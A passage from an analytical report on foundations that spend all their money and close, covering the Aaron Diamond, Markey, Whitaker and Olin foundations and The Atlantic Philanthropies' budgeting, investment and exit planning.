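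Government funding then grew very quickly. The federal figures below come from Steckel's *Federal expenditures for HIV research, education, prevention, medical care, and cash assistance*.

| Year | Federal spending on HIV research | The foundation's work on AIDS |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $84 million | First two grants, $300,000 in all |
| 1987 | $344 million | Grants of $1.1 million; Joseph asks for a laboratory |
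| 1991 | $1,275 million | The research centre opens |
| 1996 | $1,653 million | The foundation closes |

The federal government spent about $11.8 billion on HIV research from 1987 to 1996, and the foundation's $50 million equalled about 0.4 percent of that. *AIDS Research at the NIH Part I* (1992), a review by the activists of Treatment Action Group, counted 2,625 outside grants and contracts in the NIH's AIDS programme for the year the centre opened. Gellhorn's argument that AIDS was short of money was strongest in 1985 and 1986, but the foundation had awarded less than $2 million for AIDS research by the end of 1987. It gave nearly all of its AIDS money after federal spending had risen sharply.

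A small share of the money can still matter a great deal. Irene Diamond could pay for a new building and an untested director on her own judgement, which a government committee would have found difficult. But other scientists were close behind the centre or keeping pace with it. In January 1995 Ho's team showed that HIV multiplies very rapidly throughout the infection, which helped explain why single drugs failed. A team led by George Shaw at the University of Alabama at Birmingham reported the same finding in the same issue of *Nature*, so that discovery, at least, would have come at the same time without the centre.

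Nobody can know what Ho would have done if he had stayed in Los Angeles, where he was already doing notable work on HIV, or how much sooner other doctors adopted early combination treatment because of his enthusiasm for it. The centre most likely brought effective treatment forward by some months at most, and possibly not at all. Even a short gain would have been valuable, because AIDS was killing about 270 people a month in New York City alone in 1987.

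The centre could probably have existed without the ten-year limit, but the limit made a much larger AIDS programme possible. A perpetual foundation with $124 million, spending 5 percent a year, would have had $6.2 million a year for all its work. It could have afforded Joseph's laboratory, but it could hardly have added the fellowships without giving up most of its work in education and the arts. McGee thought the short life also made the staff bolder, because they did not have to worry about job security. Silver disputed that spending down in itself improves a foundation's focus or strategy.

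### The centre after 1996

In July 1996, five months before the foundation closed, Rockefeller University made Ho a professor, and the centre became affiliated with the university. Philanthropy Roundtable says the centre had built a broad base of support by the time the foundation's money ran out.

The centre still had its original patron, however. Irene Diamond had her own fortune, and she and McGee went on to run the Irene Diamond Fund. The fund continued to support the centre, according to The Advocate's *AIDS philanthropist Irene Diamond dies* (2003), and it made grants for at least eight years after her death in 2003. The centre's survival is therefore weak evidence that a research institute can manage alone once a limited-life foundation has closed. The centre joined Columbia University's medical centre in January 2020, with Ho still in charge.

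## Three foundations that built a field and then closed: Markey, Whitaker and Olin

After the Aaron Diamond Foundation closed, its AIDS research centre could still turn to Irene Diamond for money. Few grantees of limited-life foundations have a patron like her. Three American foundations that closed between 1997 and 2006 withdrew more completely, and each had funded a whole field instead of a single institution. The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust supported basic medical research, the Whitaker Foundation biomedical engineering, and the John M. Olin Foundation conservative ideas, especially in law.

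Building a field means paying for what it needs to keep going, such as university posts, laboratories and training. Most of these cost money every year, so a funder that intends to leave has to find someone else to pay for them.

### Lucille Markey's fifteen years

Lucille Markey owned Calumet Farm, a racing stable in Kentucky. Her money came from the family of her first husband, Warren Wright, who had made a fortune in baking powder and part-owned an oil field in Texas. Gulf Oil's fixed 50-year lease on the field ran out in 1975, after an embargo had pushed up the price of oil, and the owners won new leases at far higher rates. That same year, Markey signed the will that created her trust.

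Lucille Markey's interest in medical research developed slowly, partly because she and her second husband had both been ill. The National Research Council's *Bridging the Bed-Bench Gap* (2004) recounts that she sent her lawyer, Louis Hector, to see how two large medical charities worked. She concluded that others already looked after health care, so she wrote "basic medical research" into her will. Her trust had to spend everything within 15 years of her death.

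She gave four reasons for the limit. She wanted as much money as possible to reach researchers quickly, and she wanted to know who would manage it. She did not want to pay for a permanent bureaucracy, and she thought any foundation's purpose could become obsolete. Rosenwald shared the last two reasons. She dealt with her worry about managers by naming five trustees she knew well. Hector, who had drafted the will, became chairman, and three of the five served until the end. She also put the limit in the will itself, which protected it better than the separate letter Aaron Diamond's lawyer wrote.

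Markey died on 24 July 1982, and the trust finished its work on 15 June 1997, five weeks before its deadline. It started with about $300 million, and investment income and oil royalties brought its total resources to $549.5 million. It gave away $507.2 million and spent $29.1 million, or about 5 percent, on administration. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* put its spending at about $40 million a year. A perpetual foundation with $300 million and a 5 percent payout would have started by spending $15 million a year.

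A lawsuit over natural gas prices interrupted this pace. From 1985 until the autumn of 1987, the trustees stopped most grants because they did not know how much money the trust would keep. They kept funding young scientists but started almost nothing else. The trust could not extend its life to make up for the lost time. When the case ended, the trustees awarded 21 large research grants, worth $105 million, in one financial year.

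They still reached the halfway point on schedule. By then the trust had given about $240 million, a little under half of its eventual total. King reported in *Lucille Markey Trust Sets Agenda For Going Out Of Business* that the trust also held close to $133 million in cash, so it could pay grantees without selling investments in a bad year.

### Paying for what happens once

The trust spent about three-fifths of its money on 92 grants to research programmes at universities, hospitals and institutes. The National Academies' *Outcomes of the Research Program Grants* lists them by year. The evaluation's totals for these grants range from $310 million to $325 million, and the yearly figures add up to $316 million.

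| Financial years | Grants awarded | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | $38.0 million | $7.6 million |
| 1988–89 | 24 | $125.7 million | $5.2 million |
| 1990–92 | 26 | $98.1 million | $3.8 million |
| 1993–95 | 37 | $54.5 million | $1.5 million |

The early grants mostly created or enlarged departments and research centres. Later grants mostly went to individual scientists, and many of the last ran for three years instead of five. The evaluators describe this as a change in the trustees' focus. The deadline alone would have pushed them in that direction, since a trust with two years left cannot oversee the building and staffing of a new institute. About 30 percent of grantees asked for extra time, some for as long as four years, usually because they could not recruit the right scientist or finish a building on schedule.

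The Markey trustees could not renew a grant after the trust closed, so they tended to pay one-time costs. They spent $62.7 million on major equipment and $30.4 million on construction and renovation, and they paid universities' costs of setting up newly hired professors. The universities agreed to cover the running costs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) often would not pay for buildings and large equipment, but it would pay for experiments, so a scientist with a Markey laboratory could apply to the NIH for money to run experiments there.

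The best-known example is Eric Lander. The trust paid part of his laboratory's costs at the Whitehead Institute for five years while he worked on new methods of mapping genes. He later won 11 NIH grants and came to lead the world's largest academic genome centre. A group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that began in 1991 by studying memory in fruit flies also grew after its early results.

These examples are selected successes. The evaluators visited 19 grantees and named several programmes that had lasted, but they did not count how many of the 92 survived. They could not judge the scientific results either, because the trust had asked only for brief reports, which followed no common format. Many grantees had also mixed its money with other grants, and some had changed their plans without recording why.

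Light reporting was among the things grantees liked best about the trust, and it helped keep administrative costs low. But it is a bigger drawback for a limited-life foundation than for a perpetual one, which can go back to its grantees ten years later and collect the missing information. Markey's trustees commissioned the evaluation near the end of the trust's life, when it was too late to collect most of the data.

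The trustees also chose people who were likely to succeed. They invited established scientists to propose ideas and sometimes worked with them for years on a proposal. They funded 12 percent of the proposals they reviewed, while the NIH funded about 20 percent of applications for its standard research grant over the same years. A strong scientist at a rich university may well have found money elsewhere, so the survival of a Markey programme is only modest evidence of the trust's effect.

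### The scholars and the candidates who missed out

The trust's programme for young scientists was much smaller, at $59.8 million, but it left better evidence. From 1985 to 1991 a committee of scientists chose 113 Markey Scholars, about 16 each year from around 175 applicants. They were postdoctoral researchers, scientists who have finished their doctorates but still work in somebody else's laboratory. The trust supported each scholar for up to three more years of training and then for five years as a junior professor. Each award was worth $570,000 to $711,000.

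*The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust Scholars Program* (Isaacs, 2006) explains how the awards worked. Scholars could take the money with them to another university. Those with medical degrees were guaranteed about three-quarters of their time for research, and the trust sometimes had to remind department heads of this. Laboratory funding shrank towards the end of the award, which gave scholars a reason to find other funders before it ran out.

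The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006) compared the 113 scholars with two groups of unsuccessful applicants: 63 "top-ranked candidates", who had reached the final round of selection, and 64 "competitive candidates", who had not. Researchers examined CVs, citation records and the NIH's grants database for roughly the first ten years after each person's training, and interviewed the scientists by telephone.

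| Outcome | Scholars | Top-ranked candidates | Competitive candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured and promoted* | 100% | 63% | 57% |
| Full professor* | 51% | 11% | 12% |
| At a leading university* | 60% | 24% or 34% | 10% or 26% |
| Average years to tenure | 5.4 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Median journal articles in 14 years | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Median citations of those articles | 2,475 | 1,426 | 980 |
| NIH grants in ten years | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
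| Years to first R01 grant | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

\* These figures cover only the 87 scholars, 55 top-ranked candidates and 49 competitive candidates working in universities. Where two figures appear, the evaluation gives one in its table and the other in its text.

The R01 is the NIH's standard grant for independent researchers, and winning one is the usual sign that a young scientist no longer depends on a mentor. The scholars won their first R01 about a year and a half sooner than either comparison group, a statistically significant difference. Isaacs's interviews suggest this was because the award gave scholars the time and supplies to gather preliminary results, which strengthened their first application to the NIH.

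The top-ranked candidates are the fairer comparison, because the selectors rated them nearly as highly as the scholars. They won about as many NIH grants as the scholars, but the scholars had a large lead in citations and tenure. The award may have helped the scholars, or the selectors may have picked people who would have done best anyway. The evaluation committee says in the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* that it could not separate the two explanations. If the selectors had any skill at spotting talent, the gaps in the table are larger than the effect of the money. One scholar said in an interview that the winners "would have done fine regardless".

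Comparing people who narrowly won an award with people who narrowly missed one would have come closer to an answer, but with only 16 awards a year, very few people would have been near the cutoff.

Some of the gain may also have come from displacing other researchers. Scholars told Isaacs that the trust's annual meetings introduced them to scientists who sat on NIH review panels, and that it helped when a reviewer had met them. If so, part of the award's value lay in helping its holders win grants and jobs that would otherwise have gone to others, since improving one candidate's CV does not create more tenured posts at leading universities.

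Two-thirds of the top-ranked unsuccessful candidates had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a very large private funder of medical research, or from other private foundations, and 90 percent said lack of funding had not cut short their training. The evaluation therefore compares a Markey award with the next best grant available, which is the right comparison for a foundation deciding whether to enter a field. This also makes the citation figures more impressive.

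Those citation figures rest on small numbers, because the researchers had usable records for only 29 of the top-ranked candidates. Only two of the 29 came from the first year's intake, and both had few citations. Leaving that year out changes the averages very little, from about 3,800 to 3,700 citations each for the scholars and from about 2,000 to 2,100 for the top-ranked candidates.

The trust paid for the evaluation, as Philanthropy Roundtable notes. The committee still reported the result least favourable to the trust, the tie in NIH grants, and criticised the lack of data on the research programmes. It was less careful when it recommended limited life to other donors, because it credited the 15-year term with keeping the trust focused without comparing the trust with any perpetual foundation.

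### What other funders copied

Medical research as a whole did not depend on Markey. In 1996 the NIH awarded more than $8 billion in grants, about 200 times what the trust spent in a typical year. The effect of the trust's closing is better judged by whether anyone continued the particular kinds of support it had added.

Several funders continued Markey's work with young scientists. In 1998 another National Research Council committee recommended grants, based on the Markey Scholars awards, to carry researchers from postdoctoral work into their first independent post. The NIH made its first awards of this kind the next year. It later created the Pathway to Independence awards and planned to make between 150 and 200 of them, more than the trust had made in total. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a medical research charity, also modelled its career awards on Markey's. Other funders went on to support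 the scholars themselves, and 18 of the 113 became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

The committee concluded that no other funder of medical research had taken over Markey's large programme grants. The departments that Markey had paid for could carry on, but a university that wanted to start a new one in 1998 could no longer ask the trust for money.

The scholars' programme was easy to copy and met a need that other people had already noticed. When the trustees designed it in 1984, their advisers were worried that the NIH was supporting fewer postdoctoral trainees and making fewer new awards to young scientists, according to the National Research Council. The NIH might eventually have acted without Markey's example, but the 1998 recommendation makes it likely that the example influenced the form its action took.

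### Whitaker and biomedical engineering

Biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medicine in devices such as pacemakers and artificial joints, was a much smaller field, so one foundation could change it far more. Uncas Whitaker founded AMP, a manufacturer of electrical connectors. The Whitaker Foundation began work after he died in 1975, gave away more than $700 million, and closed in 2006.

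Whitaker wanted to spend the money responsibly and did not want to "create a bureaucracy", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise*. The foundation's leaders planned the closure well in advance and chose to spend everything within a limited period so that they could make larger grants.

When the Whitaker Foundation started, few American universities had a biomedical engineering department. Researchers in the field worked in electrical or mechanical engineering departments or in medical schools, where they had to compete for posts and students. The foundation helped universities set up about 30 programmes and helped pay for 13 buildings. It also gave research grants to early-career engineers.

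A department is a good investment for a funder that plans to close, because it soon has its own income from the undergraduates who enrol each year. Professors with tenure are hard to dismiss, and a university that has put up a building for a subject has a reason to keep teaching it. The foundation's grants covered the expensive first years, when a department has professors but few students, and the universities then had to keep the professors on.

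In the Whitaker Foundation's final years, its president, Peter Katona, said it was time to "see if the field can fly on its own". He evidently did not know whether it could, and the foundation could not come back if the field still needed it. Some observers worried that the closure would slow innovation by young bioengineers.

The departments survived. Biomedical engineering is now an ordinary part of large American engineering schools, and it attracts many more students than it did in 2006. But the foundation also closed at a fortunate time. At the end of 2000, Congress had created an institute for bioengineering and medical imaging within the NIH. By the time Whitaker closed, the institute's budget was about $300 million a year, so every two and a half years it received roughly as much as the foundation had given away in three decades. The medical device industry was also growing and needed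 graduates.

Universities would have opened some of these departments anyway. To find out how many, a researcher would need to compare universities that received Whitaker money with similar ones that applied and were turned down. The worry about young engineers is harder to dismiss than the worry about departments, because a university keeps its building and teaching programme after the foundation closes but does not take over the job of giving grants to unknown researchers elsewhere.

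### Olin and the fear of later trustees

John M. Olin made his money in chemicals and ammunition and set up his foundation in 1953 to defend free enterprise. He worried that later trustees would turn the money against it. Conservatives of his generation often pointed to the Ford Foundation as an example of this. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, resigned from its board in 1976 and complained that it had lost sight of the business system that had made it rich.

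By the more usual account, Olin wanted his foundation to close while people who had known him were still running it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What to Consider When Deciding Whether to Spend Down a Foundation's Assets* instead emphasises his wish to increase conservatives' influence quickly. It also reports that he required the foundation to close within ten years of his death. He died in 1982 and the foundation closed in 2005, so either his trustees missed that deadline by 13 years or, more probably, he never set it.

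That version addresses his fear better than a fixed number of years would. The risk that trustees will abandon a founder's views rises sharply when the last person who remembers him retires, and nobody can predict when that will be. The rule's weakness is that the trustees decide when their own jobs should end. Rosenwald and Markey relied less on their trustees because they set firm dates.

Closing a foundation protects donor intent only until the money is granted. After that, grantees can drift from the donor's aims as easily as trustees could have, and the foundation no longer exists to withhold further grants. A donor who fears drift therefore has to choose grantees with unusual care. The Olin foundation supported a small number of thinkers and organisations that shared its founder's outlook, including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that law students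 started in 1982.

The Federalist Society has grown far larger since Olin closed in 2005. Other conservative donors, including the Bradley and Scaife foundations, had supported it alongside Olin for years, and it had members across the legal profession. Olin's staff had been open about the plan to close, so grantees had years to look for other funding.

The foundation's largest academic project was law and economics, which judges legal rules by their effects on people's behaviour. A scholar might ask, for example, which liability rule leads companies to prevent accidents at the lowest cost. Olin spent about $68 million on the subject, mainly on centres at leading law schools such as Chicago, Yale and Harvard, where the centre still carries Olin's name. The law schools already paid the professors, and Olin's money went largely to research, seminars and student fellowships, so a school that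 lost it could shrink its programme and still keep the people who taught the subject.

### Judges who took an economics course

Olin was also one of several foundations and companies that paid for short economics courses for federal judges, which the law professor Henry Manne ran from 1976 to 1999. By 1990, about four in ten federal judges had attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied what the judges did afterwards.

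They used published opinions from the federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts. Their basic method was to compare each judge's decisions before and after the course, while allowing for changes over the same period among judges who had not attended. A judge who was always conservative does not affect the result, because the method measures only changes in that judge's behaviour.

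After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, reached more conservative decisions in economic cases, and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. District judges also imposed harsher criminal sentences. This had less to do with Olin's interest in free markets, but it is consistent with the economic theory that heavier punishment deters crime.

The main difficulty is that the judges chose to apply. A judge might have signed up because he or she was already becoming more sympathetic to business, and the course would then get credit for a change that had begun without it. The courses were oversubscribed and admitted judges in order of application, so at least the organisers could not pick the judges most likely to be persuaded. A wide range of judges attended, which also makes it less likely that a shared shift in views explains the whole result.

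Training federal judges is an unusually durable investment for a foundation that plans to close. Judges serve for life at public expense, and later courts follow their decisions, so a course lasting a couple of weeks could influence the law for decades at no further cost to its funders. The study supports the idea that Olin and its fellow donors bought lasting influence, but it cannot show how much of that influence was due to Olin, which was one funder among several. The courses also ended six years before the foundation closed.

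### How much of this came from closing

All three fields outlived their funders because richer or more permanent institutions were ready to pay, so none of the foundations had to create a new source of income. Markey's scientists moved on to NIH grants, and Whitaker's departments relied on university budgets and tuition. Olin's grantees had other donors, and its professors already had salaries. Support stopped where no successor was willing to take it over, as with Markey's large programme grants.

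Much of what these foundations achieved did not depend on having an end date. The scale of their spending certainly helped, and closing lets a donor spend for a while as much as a much richer perpetual foundation would. Markey's trustees could spend about $40 million a year because they were using up capital, but a perpetual foundation with $800 million could have spent the same amount indefinitely at a 5 percent payout rate.

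Focus helped too, but perpetual foundations can also be focused. The Markey Trust's evaluators thought its short life had kept it focused on its purpose. But the trust lasted only 15 years, and three of its original trustees served throughout. Many perpetual foundations probably keep to their purpose for that long. The argument for closing to protect donor intent depends on what foundations do in later decades, and a foundation that has closed provides no evidence about those.

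Good timing may have mattered most. Markey's advisers had identified areas of biology that were opening up just as support for young researchers was shrinking. Whitaker's departments grew alongside a new federal institute and an expanding industry. Olin's grantees found more allies among judges as Republican presidents appointed conservatives to the courts from 1981. Some of the growth in each field would have happened anyway.

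The end date itself did change one thing, the bargain with universities. Any foundation can say that a grant is not renewable, but a university may reasonably suspect that a perpetual funder will relent if a good programme is about to collapse. Markey could not relent after 1997, because it would no longer exist. A university therefore had to decide at the start whether it was willing to pay for the programme later, and the trustees had a strong reason to choose universities that were.

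The same finality leaves the funder with less influence over grantees afterwards. The Markey evaluators noted that the trust could not use the prospect of renewal to press grantees for better results, and a university that let its programme decline had no future Markey grant to lose. The Rosenwald Fund's influence on Southern school boards seems to have faded in this way. Whitaker's departments and Markey's laboratories were safer because the departments brought their universities tuition and the laboratories brought in NIH grants.

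## The Atlantic Philanthropies: how $8 billion was spent to a closing date

The American businessman Chuck Feeney made his fortune from Duty Free Shoppers, an international chain of shops he co-founded. In 1982 he set up the foundation that became The Atlantic Philanthropies, and two years later he gave it almost everything he owned. The foundation sold its stake in the company in 1996, which brought its endowment to $3.5 billion, more than ten times what the Markey trust had started with. It had awarded more than $8 billion by the time it made its last commitments in 2016.

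Atlantic paid for the fullest accounts of its own closing. Duke University produced seven histories with Atlantic's money, starting with Proscio's *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (2010). Proscio read board papers and interviewed more than three dozen people, most of them anonymously so that they would speak freely. Atlantic also published its own account, Lurie's *Operating for Limited Life*. Proscio and Lurie both describe managers' mistakes at length, so their accounts are useful on how Atlantic handled its money and its exits, but they are weaker evidence on what the grants achieved.

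### Why Feeney and his trustees wanted to spend everything

Feeney rarely explained his thinking and preferred to hand people things to read. He gave almost everyone involved in starting the foundation a copy of "Wealth", an 1889 essay in which the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie urged the rich to give their money away while alive. Feeney later called this "Giving While Living". He told his biographer that it was more satisfying than leaving money at death, and "a lot more fun".

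Feeney's trustees had four reasons for opposing a perpetual foundation. They feared that later boards would depart from the founder's mission, particularly because Feeney had written so little down. They thought permanent institutions became slow and preoccupied with their own image, as Rosenwald had argued in the 1920s. Some of them shared Feeney's wish to see results for themselves. They also wanted to make much larger grants than a foundation can afford while preserving its endowment.

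A staff member put the case for large grants to Proscio in financial terms, saying that money does more good spent now than saved if a project's social benefits compound faster than the endowment's investments. At the return Atlantic expected, about 6 percent a year above inflation, a $1 million grant today has to do as much good as $3.2 million of grants in 20 years. A campaign that wins a lasting change in the law might meet that standard, but a grant that pays an organisation's running costs for a year probably would not, unless the organisation did something in that year that it could not have done later.

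One Atlantic trustee conceded to Proscio that nobody had ever produced evidence that a single large grant now does more good than several modest ones later. The trustee still favoured spending down, because it let the foundation put a large share of its money into an opportunity that seemed ripe. The trustee said that whether Atlantic chose those opportunities wisely was a separate question.

Atlantic's reasons for spending quickly would have applied to almost any cause, and its choice of subjects added little to the case. From 2002 it concentrated on ageing, children and young people, public health, and human rights. These are long-term problems, and the trustees chose them because of the staff's expertise, the depth of the need and the chance of making a difference. They decided against some subjects, such as global warming, where delay might have been especially harmful.

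### From $450 million a year to a plan for 2016

Atlantic was spending down its endowment before anyone had decided that it should. In 1997 its first chief executive, Harvey Dale, reminded the board that nothing required the foundation to last forever. In October 1999 Feeney read the trustees a short statement proposing to raise grants, which would reach about $400 million that year, to $450 million and to give the foundation a life of 20 to 30 years. The trustees agreed in principle but did not vote. One recalled that a resolution seemed almost unnecessary, since the endowment would run out anyway at that rate of giving.

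The endowment would have run out sooner than Feeney hoped. If it was worth $4 billion, the level-payment formula shows that paying out $450 million a year would have required an annual return of about 9.4 percent to last 20 years, and about 10.7 percent to last 30. Returns like that may have looked normal in 1999, near the end of a long rise in share prices.

John Healy, who became chief executive in September 2001, wanted an explicit decision. He told the board that the figures showed the foundation was spending itself out of existence, and that staff and grantees needed to know. At a workshop in January 2002, the trustees agreed to spend about $400 million a year for 15 to 18 years, assuming a return of 5.6 percent. At that return, $4 billion supports spending of $401 million a year for 15 years or $358 million a year for 18, so the plan was sound at the shorter end of its range.

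The planners expected to spend nearly $7.5 billion in all, but 15 payments of $401 million come to about $6 billion. The two figures are consistent if the 5.6 percent return was after inflation and the payments were to rise with prices by about 3 percent a year.

Share prices were already falling, and by June 2002 the chief investment officer was warning that the endowment was shrinking fast. Lurie puts its value in 2002 at nearly $4 billion in one chapter and $3 billion in another. With $3 billion, the formula gives only $301 million a year. Healy and several trustees did not want to close earlier, because they thought it would take close to 15 years to choose programmes, build them up and leave them properly. So they kept the closing date and reduced the annual payment, the opposite of what AVI CHAI did after 2008. In October 2003 the board set a budget for new grants that would start at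 $200 million and rise by $50 million a year, reaching $350 million in the fourth year. After that, Atlantic would hold new grants at a "steady state" of $350 million a year, adjusted for inflation, until 2016.

### Safer investments that were harder to sell

Atlantic's endowment was still mostly in shares when the trustees decided to spend it. They could have removed nearly all the risk by buying inflation-linked bonds that matured in the years when grants were due. But those bonds yielded about 2 percent above inflation, and Atlantic expected its own portfolio to earn close to 6 percent. On $4 billion spent over 15 years, the lower return would have cut the yearly payment from $412 million to $311 million.

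In 2003 the board chose a middle course, moving money into hedge funds and private equity with managers who aimed to profit whether markets rose or fell. Late in 2006, on the advice of Philip Coates, the new chief investment officer, the investment committee approved the sale of all the remaining shares, bonds and commodities that moved with the market, worth close to $750 million. Some observers thought it was too early to leave a rising market, but Atlantic earned 14.8 percent in 2007, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 5.5 percent.

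In the crash that followed, Atlantic's endowment fell 16 percent from peak to trough, while many similar institutions lost twice as much. This was a success, though the comparison may slightly overstate it, because managers estimate the value of private holdings and often recognise losses late. But the safer portfolio was harder to turn into cash. An investor can sell listed shares in a day, while hedge funds can restrict withdrawals and private equity can tie up money for years.

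### Promising more than the budget

Atlantic kept within its grant budget in 2004 but would not do so again for years. Feeney had always looked for opportunities instead of following plans. In 2005 he told the board that it would not be easy to spend $350 million a year well. He would rather spend too fast and too boldly than too slowly or too timidly. By the middle of that year, several exceptional grants had pushed commitments well above the target.

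In September 2005 Healy and Coates showed the trustees how long the steady state would last under different conditions. They counted the extra grants Atlantic had already promised, then tested what would happen if it kept exceeding its budget.

| Investment returns, after inflation | If Atlantic kept to its budget | If it overspent by $20 million a year for four years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: 6.5% a year | Lasts through 2016 | Lasts through 2016 |
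| Lacklustre: zero until the end of 2006, then normal | Lasts through 2016 | Ends one year early |
| Bad: zero in the first year, a 10% loss in the next, then normal | Ends one year early | Ends two years early |

According to one of their slides, there was "NOT MUCH" room for more unbudgeted grants. The trustees agreed and resolved to keep to the budget.

But commitments ran well above target in 2006 and 2007, and more than $100 million above it in 2008. The 2008 excess alone was larger than the $80 million that Healy and Coates had spread over four years in their test. Returns of more than 14 percent in both 2006 and 2007 covered the overspending, so it had no visible consequences until markets collapsed.

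Early in 2009 the investment staff told the board that the endowment was worth less than the plan required. To pay grantees, Atlantic was selling the assets easiest to sell, and what remained was becoming harder to sell. If markets did not recover, Atlantic could run short of cash in three or four years, and in the worst case it might be unable to pay grants it had already promised.

By June 2009 Atlantic had a grant tail of about $850 million, money it had promised but not yet paid. This equalled almost two and a half years of grants at the steady-state rate. Managers could do little about it. They cut $20 million from that year's $375 million budget for new grants, but such a cut saves little cash at first. If the cancelled grants would have been paid in equal instalments over five years, it saves $4 million in the first year.

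The underlying problem was that Atlantic budgeted its commitments but not its payments. It might pay a grant over five years or all at once, so a steady budget did not produce steady payments. With a $350 million budget, Atlantic would pay $70 million in the first year if it spread every grant evenly over five years, but $210 million if it paid half of the money at once and spread the rest evenly over five years. Staff had forecast these payments successfully for years, but nobody had set a limit on them.

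In 2008 and 2009, three developments upset the forecasts at the same time. Large grants from previous years were falling due. Grantees that had lost other income in the crash, including human rights groups whose funders had collapsed in Bernard Madoff's fraud, asked for emergency help. Barack Obama's election also created opportunities to influence American policy, and many of the grants to pursue them required immediate payment.

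Atlantic responded with its first caps on cash payments. Grants and operating costs together were to stay below $550 million in 2009, with the cap falling to $500 million in 2010, $450 million in 2011 and $400 million from 2012. Staff who had planned only commitments now had to plan payments as well.

Healy and Coates had warned the board three years before the crash and shown it what would happen, so poor forecasting was not the main reason for the overspending. The trustees accepted the analysis but did not make the foundation follow it. Their deference to Feeney probably contributed. One trustee said there was such reverence for him at the table that nobody was going to oppose him on spending down. A foundation whose founder is alive and active may need more than financial forecasts to control its spending.

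The caps also did not stop Atlantic from making very large commitments. *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2014) reports that Atlantic committed more than $581 million in 2012, nearly three-quarters of it for Feeney's own initiatives. One grant, $350 million to Cornell University for a technology campus in New York, was as large as a year's steady-state budget. Atlantic could make it without breaching the caps because it did not have to pay the full amount that year.

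Atlantic still finished making commitments on schedule, at the end of 2016. Markets recovered, and its managers became more cautious. In 2011 they built a new financial model with three scenarios, the main one assuming low returns and limited access to cash. As the years passed without another crash, they released more money for grants. In 2015 and 2016 they marked down all non-cash assets by 5 to 25 percent, subtracted everything Atlantic owed or might owe, and treated the rest as available for new grants. By the end of 2016 they had moved the whole endowment into cash and similarly safe holdings.

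This caution prevented another shortage but meant that much of the money became available only when Atlantic had few staff and little time left to supervise new projects.

### Harvey Dale's alternative

Dale, who had stayed on as a trustee, questioned whether Atlantic had to sell everything. In a 2007 memo he suggested that it could keep some volatile, hard-to-sell investments, earn a higher return, and give whatever it still held at the end to a grantee or another foundation. Charity would have more money if markets did well, and the new owner could wait to sell if prices were low.

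Other trustees were sceptical. One called the idea "shadow perpetuity", because the money would outlive the foundation. Several people doubted that many grantees could manage private equity, which a small human rights group cannot use to pay salaries. A member of the investment committee pointed out that another foundation might agree to take over Atlantic's programmes in return for the assets, and the assets might then lose value. The committee discussed the proposal several times without reaching a decision.

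Years later Atlantic did something similar on a smaller scale, when it still owed Cornell $120 million of the grant for the campus and settled the debt by handing over its remaining private equity, worth close to $160 million. Cornell repaid the difference over the following year as the investments produced cash. Transferring the whole portfolio avoided an argument over who would get the best holdings. Atlantic also gave an apartment complex on San Francisco Bay to the University of California, San Francisco, and its office building in Bermuda to a local community foundation, which planned to rent out most of the space.

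These transfers support part of Dale's case, because Atlantic did not have to force a sale of its private equity. But the sceptics were right that the method suits only a few recipients. Cornell had professional investment managers and was already owed a very large sum, and few of Atlantic's other grantees were in that position.

### Fifteen years' notice and a late plan

For years, Atlantic's decision to spend down had little effect on how the staff planned, though it may well have raised ambitions. McKinsey consultants told the trustees in 2006 that the decision had "galvanized the organization", and people at Atlantic liked to quote Samuel Johnson's remark that nothing focuses a man's thoughts like knowing he will hang in two weeks.

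Healy had set up a team in 2005 to coordinate the closing. It drew up timelines for each department and asked awkward questions, including whether level spending would leave enough money for large grants at the end. After he left, the new chief executive, Gara LaMarche, wanted to review the programmes first, and the team stopped meeting in early 2007. Two years later some employees still believed it met every month, and a few worried it was secretly deciding which programmes to cut.

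In June 2008 LaMarche told the board that Atlantic had plans for its money and for keeping key staff, but none for leaving the fields and countries where it worked. The programme strategies his staff wrote over the following year still barely mentioned closing. One senior employee said everyone seemed to assume that some other programme would end first.

That November two of Atlantic's managers, David Sternlieb and David Walsh, measured how much grantees relied on its money. They counted a grantee as dependent if Atlantic supplied more than a third of its budget, and 59 of the 166 they examined did. On average Atlantic supplied 53 percent of a grantee's budget, a figure that evidently covers only those 59. Dependence was most common outside the United States, and in the Republic of Ireland 60 percent of grantees were dependent.

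Sternlieb and Walsh also calculated the cost of endowing grantees. If Atlantic set aside $350 million, a full year's grants, and the recipients earned 4 percent above inflation, the money would provide only about $20 million a year for 30 years, or $26 million a year for 20. Atlantic later ruled out endowments, mainly because of this cost.

Atlantic did not settle its final grantmaking plan until 2012, ten years after setting its end date. In *Top 10 Lessons*, a review that Lurie quotes, Atlantic concluded that it had kept making grants much as before into 2011, sometimes as if it were a perpetual foundation. This admission is more convincing than the consultants' praise because Atlantic had a strong interest in presenting limited life favourably. A distant closing date does not by itself make people plan for it. The lack of planning may have done little harm in the early years, because a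 programme with 15 years left can reasonably concentrate on getting started. But by 2008 Atlantic had only eight years of grantmaking left, and many of its grantees needed several years to find other money.

### From tapering off to large final grants

Atlantic originally planned to reduce its grants gradually in its last few years so that grantees could adjust. Christopher Oechsli, who became chief executive in 2011, thought the foundation should end with something more ambitious. In 2013 it began a final phase called Global Opportunity and Leverage, with fewer and larger grants meant to build on its earlier work. Some went to new grantees.

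To make room for this, the regular programmes had to finish earlier than staff had planned. Oechsli and Martin O'Brien, who oversaw the programmes, asked whether a grantee needed three routine renewals or would do better with one larger grant sooner. They also stopped giving programmes a fixed budget to use up, so each grant had to be justified on its own merits.

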